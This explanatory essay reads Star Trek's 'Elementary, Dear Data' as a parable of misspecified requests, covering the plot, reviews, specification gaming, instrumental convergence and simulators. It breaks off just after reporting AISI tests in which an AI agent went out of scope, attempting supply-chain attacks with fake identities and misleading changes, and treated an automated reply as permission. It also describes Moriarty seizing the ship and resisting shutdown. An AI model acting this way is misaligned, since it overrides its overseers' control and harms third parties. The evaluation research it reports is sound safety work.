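# Moriarty in Star Trek's "Elementary, Dear Data" as a parable of misspecified requests

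## What happens in the episode

"Elementary, Dear Data" is an episode of the American science fiction television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Brian Alan Lane wrote it, Rob Bowman directed it, and it first aired on December 5, 1988, early in the second season. A starship officer asks the ship's computer for a detective story with an opponent good enough to beat a colleague. The computer produces a version of Professor Moriarty, the enemy of Sherlock Holmes, who works out that his world is not the real one and gains partial control of the ship. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes use the story as a parable in which an ordinary request, made in everyday language, produces abilities and goals that nobody wanted.

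The series takes place in the 24th century aboard the Enterprise, under Captain Jean-Luc Picard. The ship's holodeck is a room in which the computer builds simulated places and characters from spoken requests. Visitors can walk through these places, handle the objects and talk to the characters. They change or stop a program by speaking to the computer, and they can call up an archway, "the arch", which holds the controls and the exit. The most important crew members in the episode are Data, an android officer with a vast memory and no emotions; Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer and Data's closest friend; and Dr. Katherine Pulaski, the chief medical officer, who doubts that a machine can have insight.

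Some terms from the study of AI help in following the plot. A specification is a statement, in words, code or a score, of what a system should produce or achieve. On the holodeck, it is whatever the user says to the computer. A misspecified request is one whose literal content differs from what the person wanted or leaves out limits the person took for granted. For example, a passenger might ask a driver for the fastest possible trip to the airport and assume, without saying so, that the driver will stop at red lights. A capability is something a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A calculator has capabilities but is not an agent, while a program that chooses its own moves to win at chess is an agent in a small way.

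### Three requests

The Enterprise is waiting to meet the USS Victory. La Forge once served under the Victory's captain and has built him a model of the old sailing ship HMS Victory. With time to spare, La Forge invites Data to the holodeck to play Sherlock Holmes, with La Forge as Dr. Watson.

The first program uses Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. Inspector Lestrade arrives at Baker Street, and Data soon recognizes "A Scandal in Bohemia" and gives the solution before anyone has investigated. La Forge freezes the program and walks out. In the ship's lounge, he explains that the fun is in working through the mystery, and that Data leaves nothing to work through because he has memorized all the Holmes stories.

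Pulaski overhears them and turns the complaint into a challenge. She grants that Data knows a great deal and can reason deductively, but says he could never solve a Holmes mystery unless he already knew the answer, because he lacks Holmes's understanding of the human soul. La Forge suggests that the computer could write a new one. Data accepts the challenge and invites Pulaski to watch.

This time Data asks the computer for a new mystery in the Holmes style. The computer joins pieces of existing Holmes plots, and Data recognizes them and solves the case as quickly as before. The computer has met the request in one sense, because Doyle never wrote this story, but it tests Data's memory just as the original did.

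La Forge then calls up the arch and asks the computer for a mystery in the Holmesian style "to confound Data", with "an opponent who has the ability to defeat him". The computer asks him to define the parameters of the program. Pulaski does not follow, and La Forge explains that the computer is asking how far to take the game. She sees a chance to limit the risk, but La Forge declines, saying the parameters will be whatever the directive requires. He restates the directive as an adversary capable of defeating Data. Most retellings give this second wording, including the episode's entry in the fan encyclopedia on Fandom. Both versions name Data as the person to beat, and neither limits how the opponent may do it.

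### Moriarty takes control

As the new program starts, Lieutenant Worf detects a power surge on the bridge. It passes quickly and nobody looks into it.

Moriarty has been standing nearby in the simulated street while La Forge works. He says he feels like a new man, then recalls La Forge's word and says "arch" aloud, and the arch appears for him. Holodeck characters are not supposed to notice the controls, let alone operate them. The timing is slightly odd, because Moriarty is already aware of the arch before La Forge asks for an opponent, as the viewer who started the MetaFilter discussion *Star Trek* (2020) noticed on a repeat viewing. No character remarks on this.

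Moriarty has Pulaski kidnapped, which at first looks like part of the game. Data and La Forge follow the kidnappers' tracks and come across an unrelated murder. Data works out almost at once that the dead man's wife strangled him. A commenter on Jammer's Reviews' *Elementary, Dear Data* points out that Data explains his deductions here from what he sees rather than drawing on a remembered Holmes plot. If so, he has already partly answered Pulaski's challenge. But the program keeps running. La Forge had asked for someone who could defeat Data, and Moriarty is watching the two of them from nearby to learn how they work.

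Data and La Forge find Moriarty in a warehouse that serves as his laboratory. He tells them he knows they are not Holmes and Watson, and he summons the arch in front of them. He also describes seeing images and having thoughts he does not understand. Then he hands Data a sheet of paper. Data looks at it and immediately leaves the holodeck. La Forge hurries after him, and Moriarty calls out to ask Data why it frightens him.

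Outside, Data tries to end the program but cannot, because something has overridden the holodeck's normal controls. He shows La Forge the paper, on which Moriarty has drawn the Enterprise in profile, a ship that no character from Victorian London could have seen. Data concludes that Moriarty has control of the computer and that Pulaski is in grave danger.

Moriarty, meanwhile, treats his prisoner as a guest. He offers her tea and scones and questions her gently, while she plays along and tries to give nothing away. He learns a great deal about the ship by questioning the same computer that created him, and uses that knowledge to build a crude device that lets him switch the ship's attitude control (control of its orientation in space) to the holodeck. When he uses the device, the whole ship lurches.

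### The crew's diagnosis

Picard calls the senior officers together. La Forge recounts the argument about whether Data could solve an original mystery and says he asked the computer for one with a worthy opponent. "Worthy of Holmes?" Picard asks. La Forge starts to answer, then realizes he asked for an opponent capable of defeating Data, and Picard swears in French.

The crew thinks that substituting Data for Holmes accounts for everything. An opponent for Holmes, a character in a book, need only be clever inside the story, but matching Data, a real officer with a machine's mind and a knowledge of the ship, takes much more. An order to end the program no longer works because of an override, which La Forge traces to the same instruction. Moriarty can also reach the ship's computer and its libraries. Counselor Deanna Troi, who can sense emotions, reports a kind of unifying force, and Data speculates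 that Moriarty has become conscious, because only a conscious opponent could defeat him.

Keith DeCandido, in a 2011 recap for Reactor, states more firmly than Data does that the holodeck had to give Moriarty sentience to make him a worthy adversary. In the episode this remains an inference. The characters never ask the computer how it interpreted the request or why it chose this way to fulfill it, and nobody reruns the program with "Holmes" in place of "Data". The episode still treats the explanation as correct, though not every reviewer has.

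Removing Moriarty from the system is harder than finding the cause. Worf proposes going in after Pulaski, and Commander William Riker, the first officer, asks about destroying the simulated figures. Data and La Forge warn that either could kill Pulaski, so Picard decides to go in and talk to Moriarty.

### The settlement

Picard and Data enter in period dress and find Moriarty much better informed than before. He calls himself a civilized abductor, though still a dangerous one. He no longer wants to beat Data. He says he has grown beyond the villain the computer first made, and he asks to go on existing after the program ends.

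Picard answers that Moriarty is a holographic image and cannot exist outside the room. Moriarty points to Data and asks whether Data is alive. He offers Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" as the test of life. In viewers' transcription on IMDb's *Elementary, Dear Data*, Picard allows that this is one possible definition, and Moriarty says it is the only one that matters to him. Without disputing this, Picard tells Moriarty that he does not want to kill him, but that the Federation, the union of planets the Enterprise serves, cannot make holodeck matter permanent.

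Moriarty frees Pulaski and returns control of the ship in exchange for a promise that the computer will store him and that people will work on a way to bring him out of the holodeck one day. Picard then ends the program. Moriarty has made a large concession on trust, since Picard could simply have him erased. The computer was supposed to supply an opponent for a game, but Moriarty never defeats Data, and what he finally asks for has nothing to do with the game.

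Afterward Picard finds La Forge in engineering with the model of the Victory, which was damaged when the Enterprise lurched. La Forge is unhappy that he endangered the ship by misspeaking a single word. Picard assures him that both ships will soon be in good order. He does not question La Forge's account of the mistake, and neither of them mentions that the computer asked for parameters.

### The cut ending and the sequel

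According to the Fandom entry, Doyle invented Moriarty for "The Final Problem" because he wanted to kill Holmes off and needed someone capable of doing it. In Lane's script, La Forge in effect gives the computer the assignment Doyle gave himself, with Data in place of Holmes. The producer Maurice Hurley traced the idea for the episode to "The Big Goodbye", a first-season story in which Picard and others play characters in a 1940s detective novel on the holodeck. The official site's anniversary article, *28 Years Later... It's Still "Elementary, Dear Data"* (2016), calls the Moriarty produced by La Forge's request only "arguably" sentient.

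In the episode's original ending, Moriarty surrendered because Picard lied to him. Holodeck matter should not survive outside the holodeck, yet Data carries the paper with the drawing out, and Picard later holds it at the meeting. Hurley explained that in the filmed ending, Picard had realized that if the paper could leave, a safeguard had failed and Moriarty could leave too, but he told Moriarty the opposite. A reader at Jammer's Reviews describes a related passage in the script, in which Data makes the deduction about the paper and impresses Pulaski. That would have settled Data and Pulaski's argument, which the broadcast version mostly drops.

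Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, had the ending removed because he thought it made Picard look deceitful. Hurley disagreed and thought it made Picard look clever, since a captain facing perhaps the greatest criminal mind in literature had to be careful. TrekCore's *Behind the Scenes* also points out that a drawing able to leave the holodeck threw into doubt everything the series had established about holograms. In the broadcast episode, the paper still leaves the holodeck, and nobody explains how. But without the original ending, viewers can take Picard at his word. He regains the ship by telling Moriarty what he believes to be true and making a promise he apparently means to keep.

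Moriarty returned in "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), after a rights dispute with Doyle's estate had delayed a sequel for years. He seems to walk off the holodeck, and he asks Picard to bring out the Countess Regina Bartholomew, a character created as the love of his life, and to make her conscious as he is. According to the recap *Star Trek* (2012), Picard refuses because the crew still do not know enough about how Moriarty came to exist to risk repeating it. Moriarty takes control of the ship again. Data then realizes that they never left the holodeck and that the Enterprise around them is a simulation Moriarty created. Picard tricks Moriarty in the same way, and Moriarty and the Countess set off to explore the galaxy inside another simulation, believing that they are free.

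## How reviewers and writers on AI have read it

Television reviewers and fans have written most of the commentary on "Elementary, Dear Data". A few writers on AI have used the episode, usually in passing. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, seem to hardly use it. A handful of searches on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, and on the preprint server arXiv found no post or paper that builds an argument on the episode. King Midas is a much better-known example of a wish granted too literally.

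People who discuss AI in *Star Trek* tend to pick other episodes. *From Nomad to the EMH Doctor* (Longo, Rubin and colleagues, 2025), the slides for an August panel, lists 22 entries under "AI gone rogue in Star Trek", but not this episode. The panelists were an AI researcher, a content designer at Google, a patent attorney and a specialist in software forensics. They define an alignment failure as an AI doing exactly what people told it to do but not what they meant, or forming goals that conflict with human ones. Moriarty could illustrate either. The slides don't explain the omission, and the list does include two *Star Trek: Voyager* episodes about violent holograms, "Revulsion" and "Flesh and Blood". The episode may have been left out partly because of its ending. The panelists observe that humans often outsmart the AI at the end of these stories, whereas Picard negotiates with Moriarty.

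Grech, Scerri and Zammit (2017), in *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, argue that powerful AI will need something like the "ethical subroutines" that govern machines in *Star Trek*. They discuss Data and the Emergency Medical Hologram, the holographic doctor on *Voyager*, but never mention Moriarty. At a convention for the franchise's 60th anniversary in November 2026, actors and AI experts on a panel each had to name the episode that best exemplifies AI. The computer scientist Mark Riedl told Georgia Tech's *Fascinating* (2026) that he chose "The Ultimate Computer", a 1960s episode in which a machine replaces the crew, because it anticipated present worries about jobs. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes Data among its examples, but it covers 13,058 moments from 783 works, so no single story matters much to it.

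### A badly worded request

Some writers accept the crew's diagnosis that La Forge should have asked for an opponent for Holmes. A typical version appears in *The Star Trek Character Falsely Blamed For Creating A Monster*, an undated article on the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot. It calls the computer "very literal-minded" and faults La Forge for giving "super-vague instructions" when a chief engineer might have known better. The article doesn't distinguish its complaint about the computer from its complaint about La Forge.

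One viewer commenting at Jammer's Reviews likes to think of the computer as a djinn that grants wishes, so people had better be careful what they wish for. Another calls the mistake "almost Asimovian logic", after Isaac Asimov, whose robots get into trouble by following their rules. A third was simply pleased that a remark from early in an episode turned out to matter later.

A listener commenting on the Mission Log podcast's page for "Elementary, Dear Data" noticed a limit in La Forge's request. The computer made an adversary who could defeat Data but not Picard, which may be why Picard is the one who resolves the crisis.

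A commenter at Jammer's Reviews suggests a way to avoid the request altogether, asking why Data could not erase the Holmes stories from his memory, play the game, and reload them afterward in half a minute. Another viewer replies that this would give the experience to a different person, and asks who would let someone wipe part of their brain to make a film more enjoyable. The first commenter still disagrees, arguing that Data cannot mind because he has no emotions.

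These are mostly passing remarks, and they repeat the crew's explanation more than they test it.

### A machine that becomes self-aware

Writers who bring up AI often focus more on Moriarty himself than on La Forge's words. Great Books Guy's blog review *Stardate* (2024) describes an episode in which the holodeck runs amok and "artificial intelligence goes rogue", with an underlying examination of the limits of life and intelligence. Jammer thinks the best thing in the story is the idea that a program could become self-aware and grow beyond its design, which "The Big Goodbye" had touched on a year earlier.

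The closest an alignment researcher has come to using the episode is in a short 2018 blog post by Kaj Sotala, who has published research on the risks of advanced AI. *Is the Star Trek Federation really incapable of building AI?* disputes the series' premise that Data is special because genuine AI is so hard to build. The post lists machines in *Star Trek* that already seem generally intelligent, and mentions "Elementary, Dear Data" in part of one entry. Sotala writes that holodeck characters usually keep to their roles but occasionally stray, to the point of trying to take over the ship.

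Sotala infers from the list that an AI with a restricted role works well, while one with broad autonomy and open-ended learning is very likely to get out of control. The Federation learned this from the computer in "The Ultimate Computer" and has since used AI only for narrow tasks or short emergencies. On this account, the achievement of Data's inventor was to build a general intelligence that did not go wrong, after failing with an earlier android, Lore. Sotala concludes that the Federation knows how to build general AI but has not reliably solved the alignment problem.

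Moriarty fits this pattern fairly well, because he becomes dangerous by questioning the computer and learning from its answers. But Sotala never mentions La Forge's request, and the argument would work equally well however Moriarty came about.

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, have given people a new comparison for the holodeck. In Network47's *Computer, Delete Program* (2023), a blogger recalls acting out a story with one of these models and being deliberately cruel to a character to see what would happen. The blogger then told the character that a model had created its world, which would vanish when the model shut down. The character seemed scared but curious about the outside world, and the conversation was upsetting. Months later, the blogger is confident that no consciousness was involved. A scared and curious reply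 makes sense in a story where a character learns this, and the holodeck probably works in much the same way, producing pieces of story in response to what its visitors do.

The blogger calls the remaining case, in which a character sees through the simulation and manipulates the world outside it, "the Moriarty question". The blogger seems to find it plausible that a far-future language model could produce something similar, but does not explain how a convincing reply would give it control of a ship.

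The comparison depends on a distinction between a simulator, the system that generates a character, and the simulated character, which may have goals that the simulator lacks. One commenter at Jammer's Reviews thinks there is only the simulator, and that when Moriarty claims to be more self-aware than the computer, the computer is merely playing a part. On the Mission Log page, a listener disagrees with the podcast's suggestion that the computer gains sentience by proxy through Moriarty, and argues that it created, or even gave birth to, an intelligent life. Another commenter answers that nobody can tell whether sentience passes from the computer to Moriarty or the other way. The ship is in danger in either case, because attitude control moves to the holodeck whether Moriarty is a new mind or a role the computer is playing.

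### A being with a claim to rights

Kim Louise Parrent's doctoral thesis in English, *Holo-Pursuits* (2017), contains the longest treatment of the episode. Parrent reads the holograms of *The Next Generation* and *Voyager* as an underclass that the crews create for their own use and deny a voice. In Parrent's reading, La Forge resembles Victor Frankenstein because both have a point to prove, in La Forge's case to Pulaski, and both wrongly assume that people can control what they make. Parrent accepts that La Forge's choice of words produced Moriarty, but is more interested in what the crew owe Moriarty once he exists.

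Much of the argument concerns Picard's reply when Moriarty asks whether Data is only a machine. Picard says Data is more than that, but never explains why, or why the same could not be true of Moriarty. Parrent suggests the difference is mainly social, since Data is Picard's friend and colleague while Moriarty is entertainment. Picard may also believe that a mind needs a body. Data has one, but Moriarty does not outside the holodeck. In Parrent's view, the hope of a life outside the holodeck works on Moriarty like an opiate and leads him to surrender the ship and accept deactivation.

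The sequel partly supports this unflattering view of Picard's promise. Picard has passed the problem to Starfleet's engineers, nothing has come of it, and the officer who opens Moriarty's file has never heard of him. Moriarty says he was conscious for brief, terrifying periods in storage. When Picard refuses on moral grounds to make the Countess conscious, Moriarty asks whether it is moral to deny him the woman he loves so that Picard can have an easy conscience.

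Reviewers tend to be kinder to the crew. Jammer admires the exchange of ideas between Picard and Moriarty and considers the peaceful ending true to the series' stated ideal of seeking out new life. A Mission Log listener who first saw the episode as a child had expected the crew to expose and defeat a villain, and was shocked when the two sides reached a respectful agreement.

A commenter at Jammer's Reviews is less convinced, and asks why becoming conscious should give Moriarty a conscience. The question is a good one, because the evidence that he has outgrown villainy is mostly his own word, and in the sequel he deceives the crew for most of an episode. Moriarty could be dishonest and still have a claim to exist, but Picard would then have more reason for caution than Parrent allows. Parrent does not apply any of this to real machines, and says in a note that advanced "real-world" artificial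 beings are not the focus of the thesis.

### Whether the wording was to blame

Jammer rejects the crew's diagnosis and thinks the episode "makes a mountain of a molehill" out of La Forge's slip. Jammer cares more that the computer can create a sentient being at all, whether or not one wrong word caused it to do so this time.

Several commenters on the review have similar doubts. One argues that if a slip of the tongue could create Moriarty, somebody in the Federation would have found out long ago and there would be safeguards. Another asks why the captain cannot reverse a command, as the administrator of an ordinary computer could. One viewer also thinks it unlikely that the computer would give a game character what must be classified information about the ship. And the series had presented Data's brain as a landmark invention, yet here the holodeck produces an equivalent by accident.

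Some of these viewers point to the first-season episode "11001001", in which aliens called the Bynars worked on the ship's computer and created Minuet, an unusually lifelike holodeck character. If some of their programming remained, the computer could have had an ability that nobody knew about. The characters never raise this possibility, which the same viewers consider a missed opportunity. Sotala's theory would also explain Moriarty, without the Bynars, because it assumes that starship computers already have general intelligence and that narrow roles usually keep it in check. One commenter points out that Data's brain fits inside his skull, while Moriarty runs on a computer core the size of a building.

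Jammer is surely right that the request could not have created Moriarty by itself, since the same words spoken to a weaker computer would have produced a disappointing villain. But the words may still have mattered, because an ability can go unused until someone asks for something that requires it. The objection matters more for preventing a repeat. Anyone who agreed with Jammer would limit what the computer can create and what its characters can reach, rather than rely on officers to choose their words well.

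### When Moriarty became aware

Other viewers doubt that Moriarty became aware only after the computer reprogrammed him. Giant Freakin Robot takes his early notice of the arch as evidence that he already had some self-awareness, which would make La Forge only partly to blame. Parrent also thinks Moriarty is aware of something beforehand, because he watches the group from the fog and reacts with surprise and interest as La Forge speaks, while the other holodeck characters do not notice the arch. One commenter at Jammer's Reviews says he already seems to be scheming.

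This is weaker evidence than it first appears. Moriarty feels like a new man and calls up the arch himself only after the request. Parrent describes the computer as creating a new Moriarty and endowing him with consciousness so that he can defeat Data. The two claims are compatible if he was a slightly unusual character beforehand and the request turned him into something much greater. The series never explains it, and the filmmakers may also have wanted the audience to see the villain early and given little thought to what that implied.

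If Moriarty was already aware before La Forge made his request, though, asking for an opponent for Holmes instead would not have prevented it. The program was already running, and it came from Data's request for a new mystery in the Holmes style, which nobody has called badly worded. La Forge's request might then explain why Moriarty became so powerful, but not how he came to have a mind.

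## What was wrong with the request

The crew blames the problem on La Forge saying "Data" instead of "Holmes". Saying "Holmes" might have prevented the danger, but it would probably also have spoiled the game. The first two programs already had mysteries at Holmes's level, and Data solved both almost at once. Pulaski's challenge was also about Data, and only a mystery that was hard for him could settle it. Naming Data was therefore close to what everyone wanted.

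The request had three other faults. La Forge set the opponent's ability relative to Data's, without knowing what it would take to match him. He didn't confine the contest to the story, so the opponent could use anything that helped against Data, including the ship. And nobody had to approve what the computer would build before the program started.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Data has a strength of 100 and that an opponent of strength *s* beats him with probability *s*/(*s* + 100). A villain fit for Holmes has a strength of 60, and a villain with a mind equal to Data's has a strength of 100. Control of the ship adds 60 to either villain's strength.

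| Opponent | Total strength | Chance of beating Data | At least an even chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit for Holmes | 60 | 37.5% | No |
| Equal to Data | 100 | 50% | Yes |
| Fit for Holmes, with ship access | 120 | 54.5% | Yes |

If "capable of defeating Data" means having at least an even chance, the last two opponents both qualify. Barring access to the ship rules out the last one and leaves the one with a mind equal to Data's. The ship would be safer, but the crew would still have created such a mind for an afternoon's entertainment. Anyone who thinks Moriarty has a claim to rights would think the same of this opponent.

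By contrast, limiting the opponent's mind but not his access still gives him an even chance, because even a dull villain with a strength of 40 reaches 100 once he controls the ship. On these numbers, the computer could have met the request without building a remarkable mind. Data overlooks this simpler route when he guesses that only a conscious opponent could defeat him.

How strong the opponent must be also depends heavily on what "capable" means. If it means having a reasonable chance, the villain fit for Holmes already qualifies, since he would win more than one game in three. If it means winning nine times out of ten, the opponent needs a strength of 900, nine times Data's. La Forge didn't specify which he meant, so the computer had to choose.

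The formula's main weakness is that it treats strength as a single quantity. Controlling a starship doesn't help anyone work out who strangled a man in Victorian London. It helps only if the contest can spread beyond the mystery, which La Forge had not ruled out.

### King Midas and the question nobody asked

The story of King Midas has the same structure. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) tells a version in which a genie offers the king a wish. Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, and the genie grants exactly that, so his food, water and finally his daughter turn to gold.

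In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warns of a more general problem. If a system is optimizing something that depends on many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, which is bad if people care about any of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* gives the example of a robot told to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner. It finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat, which the owner cared about but had not mentioned. Similarly, La Forge asked for an opponent able to defeat Data but did not mention Pulaski's safety, control of the ship or the crew's power to end the program, and all three changed in ways that helped Moriarty.

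Van Roy suggests the story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what Midas wanted and had asked him, "are you really sure? even food?" The holodeck computer did ask for parameters, but the genie's question is better because it is about the consequence Midas has overlooked. La Forge might have accepted an opponent as intelligent as Data, but he would surely have hesitated if the computer had told him that this opponent could override an order to end the program.

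Such a question works only if the computer can foresee what its creation will do, and it may not have expected Moriarty to call up the arch. Asking about every detail would also make the holodeck tiresome to use. Van Roy recommends learning more about someone's wishes mainly when uncertainty about them creates a large risk, and an opponent who can affect the real ship seems to be a clear case of such a risk.

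Van Roy also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. The crew thought they could interfere until Data tried to end the program and failed.

### Why this is not a loophole

AI researchers often use the term specification gaming for cases where a system does what someone asked but not what they wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Researchers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In another example, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting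 green blocks along the course, so it went around in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues also use Midas as an example, so their definition is broad enough to include him. It can include Moriarty too, if the intended outcome was only a game. But in the Lego and boat examples, the system exploits a loophole and the designers do not get what they wanted. The red block never ends up on the blue one, and the boat never finishes the race. The second holodeck program, which pieced together its "new" mystery from old plots, failed in the same way. Moriarty's case is much closer to that of Midas than to that of the robot, because Midas gets real gold and La Forge gets an opponent who really could defeat Data, but both suffer from what comes with it.

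The two problems have different remedies. The Lego designers could describe their target more precisely. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But a more precise description of gold would not have helped Midas, because he had left out food. Likewise, a better definition of "defeating Data" would not have kept Moriarty away from the ship's controls.

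Krakovna and colleagues discuss this kind of omission. They imagine a traffic management system whose designers assume, perhaps without stating it or even thinking of it, that the routing software has no security holes. A sufficiently clever system could find and use the holes, but a less capable one might never find them, so the same mistake can be harmless for years and become dangerous when a better system arrives. That would explain how officers could have made careless requests on the holodeck for a long time without creating a Moriarty.

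### Why an opponent would want the ship

La Forge wanted an enjoyable mystery, and a strong opponent was only a means to it. Van Roy's notes include a small model of what can go wrong when a designer rewards the means as if it were the end. An agent waits in an ordinary state, then passes through a stepping stone to reach a prize. Say the wait takes 100 steps, the stepping stone costs 1 point and the prize is worth 1,000. Each cycle takes 102 steps and earns 999 points, or almost 10 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a score of 50 because it leads to the prize. The agent can then get 50 points per step by staying on the stepping stone forever, though by the designer's real values it loses a point at every step. Similarly, the program in the episode keeps running after Data solves the strangling, because La Forge had asked for an opponent.

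If Moriarty's goal is to defeat Data, the ship is a means to that goal. Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the general argument in a March 2008 talk based on a paper called "The Basic AI Drives". In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. It has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, because they would help it play better. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would play less chess if it had a different one. Omohundro argues that this holds for any goal and any way of building the system, provided that the system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

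The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include survival, resources, better technology and many kinds of information. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the pioneering work.

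La Forge wanted an opponent with a fair chance, but an opponent who wants to win has no reason to stop there. In the formula, more strength always raises the probability of winning but never to 100%. With the invented numbers, increasing Moriarty's strength from 100 to 200 raises his probability of winning from 50% to about 67%. Increasing it from 900 to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point, but even that is worth having if it has no downside.

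Knowledge is useful for the same reason. Bostrom notes that in formal models, the value of information is the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with it and without it. A villain of strength 60 who doesn't know about the ship wins 37.5% of the time. If learning about the ship lets him take control of it, he wins 54.5% of the time, so the information is worth 17 percentage points. Moriarty's long questioning of the computer looks like curiosity, and it is also what a good strategist would do.

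This argument shows only what would help an agent achieve its goal, which is not always what the agent will do. Bostrom points out that resources and knowledge are not always worth what it takes to get them, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. An ordinary chess program does not try to take over the computer it runs on because it can choose only among legal moves, but the holodeck did not restrict Moriarty in any similar way.

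A spoken rule might not have confined Moriarty either. Omohundro expects a capable system to treat barriers to its goal as problems to solve. Even if told to stay away from the ship, an opponent as clever as Data would still have a reason to look for a way in. Giving the holodeck no connection to attitude control would be safer.

### Why self-awareness is not necessary

This reasoning does not require Moriarty to be conscious. It would also apply to a program that has no experiences but can predict the results of its actions and choose whichever gives it the best chance of defeating Data. If the program learned about the ship, it would calculate that controlling the ship raised its chance of winning. It would also try to block any command to end the program, because it could not win after being shut down. To do this, it would need accurate information about its own situation, including that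 it was running on a starship's computer.

Bostrom makes a related point about Omohundro's word "drives", which suggests an inner urge. Filling out a tax return helps people achieve many of their other goals, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it. Some critics think Omohundro's argument treats machines like people. In reply, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies the argument to companies, insect hives and bacteria.

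But a goal of winning does not explain everything Moriarty does. According to TrekToday, Data tries to concede to end the program, but Moriarty refuses to let anyone turn him off. If he only wanted to defeat Data, he might have accepted. Moriarty says he does not want to die, and by then he seems to value his life for its own sake. Bostrom observes that humans often do, whereas an artificial agent need not. Moriarty's wish to live may therefore have come from the kind of character the computer was creating, a human being from a novel, and not from the contest.

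### How a computer without goals can create a character with goals

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay about large language models. The blogger Scott Alexander explains it plainly in *Janus Simulators*. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly imagined agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that a language model is none of these. If the text it is continuing contains a character, the model works out what that character would say next.

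A model playing Darth Vader will threaten to destroy someone when asked whether it likes them, while the same model playing a friend will say yes. Neither answer reveals the model's own aims. Alexander compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without sharing any of their aims. A person determined to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone a librarian and ask for the wording, but the model just predicts the next words, even if it could explain how to make the call.

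The holodeck computer shows no sign of wanting to defeat Data, and it would presumably have created a harmless shopkeeper just as readily. Moriarty has that ambition because the computer is working out what an opponent capable of defeating Data would do. Alexander retells a story from janus in which a user gets a poor answer from a model, then asks how a very intelligent AI would answer and gets a good one. The model already had the knowledge but used it only when the text called for an intelligent speaker. La Forge's request may have worked similarly.

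Alexander thinks a system simulating an agent can be dangerous if the agent's goals are bad, even when the underlying simulator has no goals. Companies train chatbots further by rewarding answers that people like, and Alexander sees the result as a simulator that always plays the same helpful assistant. But training that rewards results could also give the underlying model goals of its own, which would make the distinction between the model and its character much less clear.

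The holodeck differs from a language model in two important ways. It makes solid objects, and it runs on a computer that can reach the ship's systems, so the device Moriarty builds inside the story moves the real Enterprise. A character in a language model can only produce text. If he announces that he has seized a ship, nothing happens unless someone has connected the model to the ship's controls.

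The holodeck computer also differs from a model that only continues text in how it would handle La Forge's request. The computer carries out orders like a genie, so it had to produce an opponent who really could defeat Data. The model would produce a plausible continuation, so its Moriarty would only need to sound like a man who could defeat Data. If the model continued to the end of the story, Moriarty would probably lose, because villains in detective stories usually do.

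## What tests of real AI systems show

In tests in 2026, some real AI systems went outside a game to win it, as Moriarty did. They were language models running as agents, which means that software carries out the commands a model writes, such as commands to open a web page or run a program, and returns the results. This lets the model take actions as well as describe them.

Most of these tests used a hacking contest called capture the flag, in which the agent has to find a protected piece of data, the flag, on a simulated network.

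### Leaving the game to win it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated contests of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The instructions listed the parts of the network that Astra was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. But internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had all failed. Other language models simulated everything Astra touched, so it could not harm anyone.

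In some runs, Astra found that its target used open-source software that outsiders could propose changes to, and it tried to slip malicious code into that software. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker hides harmful code in something the target will later install. Astra's instructions did not suggest this. It created fake identities, submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one, and wrote misleading explanations of its changes. In its reasoning, it sometimes justified the attack by claiming that nobody had explicitly forbidden it or that no other route was left.

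The researchers then added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the line and in 4 of 49 with it. La Forge could have added a similar instruction to keep the contest inside the mystery. These results suggest it would have been well worth including, though a captain could not have relied on it.

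Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, and each time the same automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Asking is little safeguard if the reply is a formality. The holodeck computer got a similar answer when it asked La Forge for parameters and he told it to use whatever the directive required.

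The figures for the added line and for permission come from ten scenarios chosen because Astra had misbehaved most in them during early testing, so they overstate how often it misbehaves in general. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behavior. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, which would give it less reason to spare the maintainers, and Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may have driven some of its behavior.

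### A contest that reached real people

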